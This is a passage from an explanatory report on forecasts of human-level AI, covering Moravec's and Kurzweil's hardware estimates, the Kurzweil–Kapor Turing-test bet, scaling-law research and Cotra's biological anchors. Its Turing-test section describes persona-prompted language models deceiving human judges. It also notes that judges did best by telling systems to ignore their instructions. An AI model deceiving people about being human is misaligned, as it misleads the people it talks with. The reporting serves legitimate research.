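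Kurzweil wrote that formulas similar to his equations also apply to knowledge of human intelligence. The equations treat c₂, the rate at which a given amount of power produces new knowledge, as a constant. If discoveries instead get harder as knowledge (W) accumulates, so that c₂ is inversely proportional to W, the fall in c₂ cancels the growth in power. dW/dt is then constant, and knowledge grows linearly instead of exponentially. Even with tools that double in power every year, knowledge could grow either way, depending on how quickly the problems get harder.

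Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes an extreme case that the neuroscientist Christof Koch worked out. He assumed that the technology for measuring interactions between brain components improves at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Even then, measuring the interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years. Koch did not conclude that the brain was beyond understanding. Engineers group the parts of an electronic circuit into modules, and if the brain is similarly modular, researchers can study each module without testing every combination of neurons. Kurzweil's claim that models get simpler at higher levels depends on the brain having some such structure.

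In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen cited only an essay from 2001, and Kurzweil said the article did not address the book's arguments. He had a point, since the limited size of the genome is a direct answer to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation. But that argument concerns how much there is to learn, and Allen and Greaves also disputed how fast researchers were learning it.

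Neither side had measured that speed. AI Impacts judged Allen's claims too qualitative to show that software would miss a particular date, and thought that settling the dispute would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Kurzweil had figures for scanning resolution and database size, but these measure what goes into brain research rather than how much of the brain researchers can explain.

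### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil had already bet on 2029. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), he and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of that year. Kapor bet that none would. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

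Turing left much of the procedure open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published detailed rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent life stories. The computer has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
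- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

Meeting these conditions is much harder than fooling a casual user for a few minutes. A three-person committee picks the judges and human candidates and settles the remaining details. Each man or his representative takes one seat, and they choose a third member who holds a middle position.

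In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings and so lacks the experiences that people talk about. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, because he thought this depended on recalling facts, but he said a determined judge would ask about other things. Kurzweil planned for the machine to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of it down. He also called it "an assumption, not a result" that processing information the way the brain does would be enough to reproduce human mental activity.

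In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people and by watching vast amounts of recorded human interaction. He agreed that emotion was central and made it the main target of reverse engineering. He said that whether a machine is really conscious did not matter for the bet, because the test measures performance. He thought a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because defending an invented life story is harder than telling a true one.

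The bet tests Kurzweil's date but not his account of the software. He wins if any computer passes the Turing test by 2029, even one whose designers learned nothing from brain scans. A pass would also refute Kapor's claim that a machine without human experience can't fool a careful judge, even if it left questions about consciousness unresolved.

### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but changed much of the reasoning behind them. He lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second, matching Moravec's 1998 figure.

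He also described a slower price trend than the double exponential of 2005. He told Science Friday, a radio program, that computing power per dollar forms "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is ordinary exponential growth. The extracts on the Live Forever Club site give a doubling time of about sixteen months, whereas the 2005 curve implies about eleven months by 2023. If computing power per dollar had started at that curve's 2005 value and doubled every sixteen months, the $1,000 brain-equivalent machine would have arrived in about 2028 instead of 2023.

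The lower threshold more than offsets this, because a hundredfold reduction saves almost nine years at the slower rate. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says a dollar now buys half a trillion calculations per second. At that price, $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, which is five times his new estimate for the brain and a twentieth of his old one.

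His account of the software changed even more. In 2002 he expected future AI to combine many systems, each built by a different method, as he thought the brain did. He later told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the whole neocortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a single algorithm in about 300 million repeated modules. If so, researchers had far less to discover, but he kept his date of 2029. He admitted that the single-algorithm view conflicted with much of neuroscience.

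The 2024 book emphasizes connectionism, the approach in which networks of simple units learn from examples. A Cato Institute review credits the approach's success to cheaper computing power and training examples. In a passage that the website Prometheus Root quotes, Kurzweil now counts it as an advantage that connectionism "allows you to solve problems without understanding them". In 2006 he had already listed AI research alongside brain science as a source of ideas for intelligent machines. But if networks can learn the necessary abilities from examples, the forecast no longer depends on brain scans producing an understanding of the brain, and Allen's complexity brake is a much weaker objection. The forecast depends instead on more computing power and more examples supplying the abilities that are still missing.

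*Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024) reports that Kurzweil named three of these: remembering long contexts, common sense, and social interaction, including tone of voice and humor. In a review of Kurzweil's book, Honigmann reports Kurzweil's estimate that AI improves a little more than fourfold every year, which would make it over 1,000 times as powerful by 2029. That figure has the same gap as the yearly doubling of brain scans, because it comes with no estimate of how much AI must improve to have common sense.

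## Did the hardware arrive on time, and did the ability come with it?

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s, and Kurzweil projected in 2005 that it would buy 10^16 by 2023. Graphics cards, originally designed for video games, give home buyers the most arithmetic for their money. They perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It runs faster when it uses fewer bits to store each number, because less precise numbers take less work.

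| Number format | Peak operations per second, by Nvidia's specifications | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 |
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.05 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit, skipping half the multiplications | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 |

Language models can work with low-precision numbers, and developers commonly train them in 16 bits. At that precision, $1,000 buys Moravec's 10^14 but only a hundredth of Kurzweil's 10^16. Even the 4-bit figure, which assumes half the multiplications involve a zero and can be skipped, is only about a sixth of Kurzweil's.

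The price of computing has also stopped falling as fast as either man expected. The previous top card, the RTX 4090 of 2022, cost $1,599 and performed 8.3 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, or 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000, the same as its successor. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips in general grows faster, by a factor of 1.49 a year, but at that rate $1,000 would not buy 10^16 16-bit operations per second until about 2036.

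These are peak speeds for a card alone. Developers training large models typically achieve a third to a half of the peak, which would make the dates another two or three years later.

Moravec's unit causes a bigger problem. He counted general-purpose instructions, which include comparisons and decisions about what to do next as well as arithmetic. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, executes 320,000 MIPS. That is about 1/300 of the 100 million MIPS he expected in home computers before 2030. From 100 MIPS in 1997, this measure has doubled about every 29 months, and at that pace it would reach his figure in the mid-2040s.

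However, Moravec did give credit for specialized chips. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, although its general-purpose power was 1,000 MIPS. By the same convention, a graphics card should count for work like the retina's, which repeats a few steps over a million points. So his forecast looks roughly right for the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need, but much too early for computing in general. Memory has also lagged. He thought a brain-equivalent machine would need 100 million megabytes, and the RTX 5090 has about 32,000.

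### The largest machines and the brain estimates

Supercomputers passed both figures long before cheap machines came close. The TOP500 list ranks them by how fast they solve a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, three years earlier than Moravec had forecast in 1998, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011.

Moravec's 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010 also came true. In 2004, he reported that Virginia Tech had reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. He added that no supercomputer that fast was available for robotics.

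Whether any of these machines matched a brain depends on how much computation a brain is taken to perform. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He also considered how much computation programs need to do the work of a known part of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina, and how physics limits the computation a brain can do on about 20 watts.

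Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. His central figure is ten times Moravec's estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. Kurzweil's 2024 estimate of 10^14 falls within the range Carlsmith estimated from synapses.

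That range is too wide to date hardware parity closely. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 bought the low end, 10^13 operations per second, by about 2016. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, it would buy the high end, 10^17, in about 2044. Parity at $1,000 could therefore fall anywhere from a decade ago to almost two decades from now.

### Was computing power the pacing factor?

No general ability appeared in 2005 or 2011. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the much more capable GPT-4 in 2023, when $1,000 bought roughly Moravec's 10^14. He may have been right about what sets the pace of AI, or the dates may have matched for other reasons.

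Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher, thinks Moravec was right. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reproduces part of an essay in which he recalls spending months at Oxford designing vision systems with helpful assumptions built into their structure. In early 2021 a simpler system beat his because its developers used far more computation to train it. He also revives an argument from Moravec's 1976 paper, that intelligence evolved somewhat independently in octopuses and their relatives, birds, whales and primates. Albanie takes this to show that intelligence tends to appear wherever there are enough neurons.

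Albanie's experience at Oxford is good evidence that extra training compute can beat careful design in a field where researchers had thought design mattered most, but it is not evidence that matching the brain's speed brings general ability. The animal examples don't settle whether it does, because evolution supplied a very long search as well as neurons. New Savanna replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. It argues that larger language models alone won't be enough, because some problems call for pattern recognition and others for step-by-step manipulation of symbols. Its example of combining the two is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions.

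A better case for Moravec comes from the factory computer he imagined for training robots, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor. The following is arithmetic, not a forecast he made. If the robot runs at 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer runs at 10^17, and in a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds it performs:

10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Moravec's machine would have needed about five weeks for GPT-3 and a little over six years for GPT-4. The match is close, but he offered the factor of 1,000 only as a possibility. In a year, the machine would have performed 3 × 10^22 FLOP with a factor of 10, far too little to train either model, and 3 × 10^26 with a factor of 100,000, more than enough for both.

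Running at its benchmark speed from 2011, the K computer could have completed GPT-3's training in about a year. GPT-4's training would have taken about 60 years. Researchers in 2011 therefore lacked the hardware for GPT-4, but for GPT-3 they mainly lacked the method, the prepared data and a year's access to a national supercomputer. Google researchers didn't publish the transformer, the network design both models use, until 2017.

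The gap between hardware and ability supports the view that software follows hardware after an interval that varies from case to case. This view fits almost any date, so it is hard to refute and of little use for forecasting. GPT-4 came 18 years after BlueGene/L reached hardware parity at Moravec's threshold, but there was hardly any delay if we count from the $1,000 machine. A forecaster can't use either interval to predict how long the next one will be.

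Cheap hardware probably did help the ability arrive sooner, by letting many researchers run experiments. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Together the cards performed about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec had described this kind of progress, in which AI improves as researchers get faster machines. It did not depend on reaching parity with the brain.

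Moravec was much further off in believing that nobody would spend $20 million on one artificial person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Developers could justify the expense because one trained model can serve millions of users. Moravec had expected many robots to share the factory computer's results, but he didn't consider that this sharing could justify a higher price. If he had, he might have expected developers to spend the money, and AI to arrive, sooner.

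Kurzweil's account of the software matches events less well than Moravec's. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, but the systems of the 2020s learned from text. Neurons inspired the original neural networks, but training GPT-4 didn't require anyone to work out what each region of the brain does. To the extent that Kurzweil's dates depended on that work, their agreement with recent progress is a coincidence.

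### The Turing-test trials

Kurzweil chose the Turing test as his measure of ability, and language models have now done well in short versions of it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and then pick the human. They ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

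The researchers gave some of the models a persona prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 more 15-minute games, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| System | Persona prompt | Minutes | How often judges picked it as the human |
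|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | – | 15 | 17% |

A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. ELIZA's low scores show that judges weren't just guessing, so GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona did succeed at imitation. Their success is weaker evidence of intelligence, because judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the system to ignore its instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making mistakes as a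 person would.

Critics have questioned both the scoring and the length of such tests. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a perfect imitator should score 50%, so a machine that beats people has not shown it is indistinguishable from them. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that a machine can outscore most of them by fitting the judge's expectations better. This reasonably defends the result as a measure of deception, but it also means scores may fall as people learn what to expect from machines.

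*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the opposite result. The experiment had no time limit, and judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran the game from which Turing derived his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the men deceived them far more often than the model did.

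The model and its instructions explain more of the difference than time does, judging by the failure of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without the persona. These judges took an average of 14 minutes to identify the computer, but Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of a game's length on accuracy, and the 15-minute games with GPT-5 suggest the same. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt told it to write in formal language, which may have given it away. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how a newer model with a better prompt would do.

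### Where the bet stands

None of these trials settles Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. The bet's rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. The longest games that Jones and Bergen ran lasted an eighth of that, and their judges had to split the time between two conversations. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work. The bet's committee can choose judges who know how to identify a language model, and Kapor's representative has good reason to ask for them.

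The scoring differs too, because the bet also requires the computer to rank at least as high as two of the three people. Even if judges couldn't tell the machine from a person, it would miss that target by chance in a substantial minority of trials. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules include no method for combining their results.

The final session is in 2029, but the rules Kurzweil published let him or any committee member call an earlier one by raising the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two early sessions. Kurzweil has been cautious about claiming victory. In 2014 the organizers of a five-minute test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period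 of dubious claims before a real pass.

The bet stays open until the end of 2029, and forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in October 2025 gave an AI an 85% chance of passing under the bet's rules. In July 2025, traders in a small Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put his chance at 60%. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so traders also had to consider whether anyone would organize 24 hours of interviews for each trial.

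## What do loss scaling laws measure, and how well have they held?

Moravec and Kurzweil could only wait to see whether computer prices followed their curves. Researchers who fit scaling laws can run experiments instead.

### From learning curves to a formula

Theorists had long predicted that a learning program's error falls as a power law, meaning in proportion to the number of training examples raised to a fixed negative power. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field, they trained models on portions of a dataset that roughly doubled in size each time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas most theories gave −0.5 or −1. At −0.07, doubling the data reduces the error by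 about 5%. Better network designs reduced the error but didn't change the exponent. If that is true in general, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the same approach to training compute and to model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training). They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute lowered it by 11%. This relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules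 for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the published results and found an exponent of about −0.05 in nearly every study that fitted a pure power law.

A pure power law predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero, but no model can reach zero loss because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to flatten. They calculated that at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their law for compute would start to predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. The two laws crossed at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this might be roughly the entropy of natural language, the average surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor.

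Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put such a limit into the formula itself:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. Even an ideal predictor would have this much, because it could know how likely each continuation was but not which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the additional loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the additional loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. The team, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The best fit they reported was:

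L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

For a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the larger model needs a hundred times the compute, 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10^23. The total loss falls by 6%. Most of it is the irreducible loss, E, and the part above E falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

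The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. This small gain compounds, so across 100 tokens the larger model typically gives the actual text about 200,000 times the probability that the smaller one does. However, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while average loss falls smoothly, scores on individual tasks may rise, level off or get worse.

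### Predictions that could have failed

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of that size, trained on more than four times as much text, needs about the same compute, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for it. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large and varied test collection.

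This was an extrapolation, because Chinchilla used almost 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets in the team's experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher, possibly including some of the test passages, which would exaggerate its advantage. They also had only these two models to compare at that scale.

OpenAI made a more direct test with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the final loss, without using any results from the run itself. It tested the prediction on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI describes the result as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the predicted curve,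 but the text gives no error figure. Nobody outside the company could check the prediction beforehand, but OpenAI had a financial reason to get it right, since it was using the curve to plan a very expensive training run.

No price curve has passed a comparable test. Computer prices depend on what many companies do, and nobody can rerun a decade with a different chip budget. Moravec's examples of robot vision combined the effects of faster machines and better programs. In a scaling experiment, researchers vary the compute while keeping the training method the same, so they can measure the effect of compute. They also find out within months whether a prediction was wrong, whereas Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of hardware prices failed only after 18 years.

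A scaling law describes well-tuned models, and tuning them takes many trials. A developer who trains a large model badly will get a higher loss than the law predicts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying different hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. No law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, which partly explains why laboratories get regular results at large scale.

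### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The teams led by Kaplan and Hoffmann agreed that loss falls smoothly with scale but disagreed sharply on how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's implied increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. Many developers had favored larger models, in line with Kaplan's results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20.

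Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the learning rate was still too high when they recorded losses for shorter training, and those losses were worse than properly finished short runs would have achieved. Kaplan's models were also mostly smaller, and Hoffmann's team found a slight curve in the relation, so projections from very small models can go wrong. When both were trained with 10^21 FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann's method recommended, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation.

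Lourie and colleagues report that Porian and others (2024) traced the disagreement to other causes: how each team counted parameters, how long it spent raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether it retuned its settings for each model size.

Kaplan's curves fitted the data very well, but the advice drawn from them was wrong. Flaws in the method affected the runs systematically, so the results still fell on a smooth line. A good fit over many orders of magnitude therefore doesn't establish that a curve shows the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

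### How uncertain is the irreducible loss?

Hoffmann's formula also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they estimated the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colors of points in a published chart, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because DeepMind's team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fit was also poor because the team's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as DeepMind's team later confirmed.

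The same mistake made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin as narrow as the one in the 2022 paper would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit was:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The practical advice held up under the new fit, which implied about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the faulty fit had implied about 70. The new ratio agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with how it trained Chinchilla. The estimate of irreducible loss changed much more than the advice did. The table compares the new fit with Hoffmann's unrounded values.

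| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The fits agree in the first row, which is well inside the range of the experiments, and diverge as the models grow. Over the measured range, a curve that falls steeply towards a high limit looks almost the same as one that falls gently towards a low limit. The data can therefore determine the loss of a billion-parameter model quite precisely and still leave the limit, E, uncertain.

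The two fits give very different estimates of how much compute a particular loss requires. Reaching a loss of 1.85 with Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters would take about 12 times Chinchilla's compute by Hoffmann's unrounded values, but about 6,500 times by the new fit. The new fit's estimate of E, the irreducible loss, also has a standard error of 0.03, so E could plausibly be 1.85, in which case no amount of compute would get a model below that loss.

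One of these fits came from a program that stopped too early, so the comparison might overstate the problem. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that good fits can also diverge widely. In four published sets of training runs, they looked for formulas that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure chose. When they extrapolated these formulas to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, and a better search would reduce it. On artificial data, however, two formulas both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

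These comparisons all assume that Hoffmann's formula has the right form, which is also in doubt. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. In most of the paper's tests outside the fitted range, the combined formula had smaller errors than Hoffmann's, in one case by a factor of about six.

The choice of curve matters even more if a forecaster leaves out the irreducible loss. Starting from a loss of 1.94, Kaplan's power law predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would lower it to 1.54, while Hoffmann's predicts 1.81. The 1.54 figure is below both estimates of the irreducible loss, E. Both kinds of curve can fit existing models well, so the experiments behind them are of limited use in choosing between these predictions.

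### Different text, different tokens

A loss of 1.94 has no fixed meaning outside one set of experiments, partly because loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a model has a loss of 1.94 nats per token and its tokens average four characters, its loss is 0.485 nats per character. A model that predicts the same text equally well with tokens averaging five characters has a loss of about 2.4 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that several of their constants depend on the tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning. For the same reason, the similarity between their guess of 1.7 for the entropy of text and Hoffmann's 1.69 is weak confirmation.

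Loss also depends on the kind of text, because some writing is more predictable than other writing. The advice about model size varies less between kinds of text than the loss does. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a collection of web pages and on computer code, and both times found that developers should increase parameters and text at nearly the same rate. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite other research in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text.

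Developers may also run out of new text. The models used to fit Hoffmann's formula saw less than one full pass through the dataset, so D counts text that is new to the model. By the team's main projection, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. If a developer has fewer and repeats them, the formula can't be used to predict how much the repetition helps. Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but Wikipedia made up only 1% of its training text.

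### When loss stopped being the main target

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even at this stage, developers no longer aim for the lowest loss they can reach with their training compute. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers often train them on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, that ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget.

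Reasoning models brought a larger change. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics question. These rewards make the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. The aim is to solve more problems, and a model can improve at this without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages.

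Developers can also use more compute at inference, when the model is answering a question, by letting it reason for longer or having it try several times and choose the best answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so its pretraining loss stays the same however much its answers improve. OpenAI reported smooth curves for o1, but they plot scores on a mathematics competition rather than loss. The scores rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning or allowed more time for each answer.

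The shift away from pretraining has also weakened the link between a model's total training compute and its ability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still stronger on most tests of reasoning, so a forecast based on total training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had chosen to put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model, and that later models would probably use more compute again.

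*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of models that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded after all later training. With pretraining compute held fixed, this score stayed nearly constant across model generations on four of six tests, but kept rising on difficult mathematics problems. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the best scores on tests of knowledge, but well below them on mathematics and on following instructions.

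Zhang and colleagues compared existing models instead of training their own, so they couldn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other changes, such as better data. The pattern still fits the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and later training adds much of its reasoning skill.

Scaling laws predict only pretraining loss, so none of this refutes them. But forecasts based on them leave out training done after pretraining, which is a growing source of progress. A forecaster could count that training as extra effective compute, but would have to estimate how much pretraining it is worth using task scores rather than loss.

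## What happened when brain estimates were joined to machine-learning trends?

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, but they don't identify how much compute would be enough for human-level work. Moravec and Kurzweil took their thresholds from the brain, but those thresholds were speeds for running a program. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), combined the two approaches. She still based the threshold on the brain, but used trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system of that size.

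### From a brain's speed to a training run

Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16, because human designs would probably be less efficient than evolved ones. Judging by existing networks, a model of that speed would have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then:

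training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the model's speed in FLOP per second and P is its number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples it needs, with K and α estimated from how existing models scale. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in seconds at human speed, it takes to get one useful piece of feedback.

For a model that learns from year-long examples, using 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the calculation is:

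10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Cotra used a range of values for each input instead of single numbers, and got a median of about 10^38.

The brain estimate affects this result twice, because a faster model also has more parameters and so needs more examples. If the model could be ten times smaller, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 60. These values of K and α also imply about two examples per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's team later recommended 20 tokens per parameter for language models. If that ratio also applied here, the threshold would be ten times as high.

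### Why task length matters so much

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its horizon is about a second, but a model that learns by running a business might not get feedback on a decision for years.

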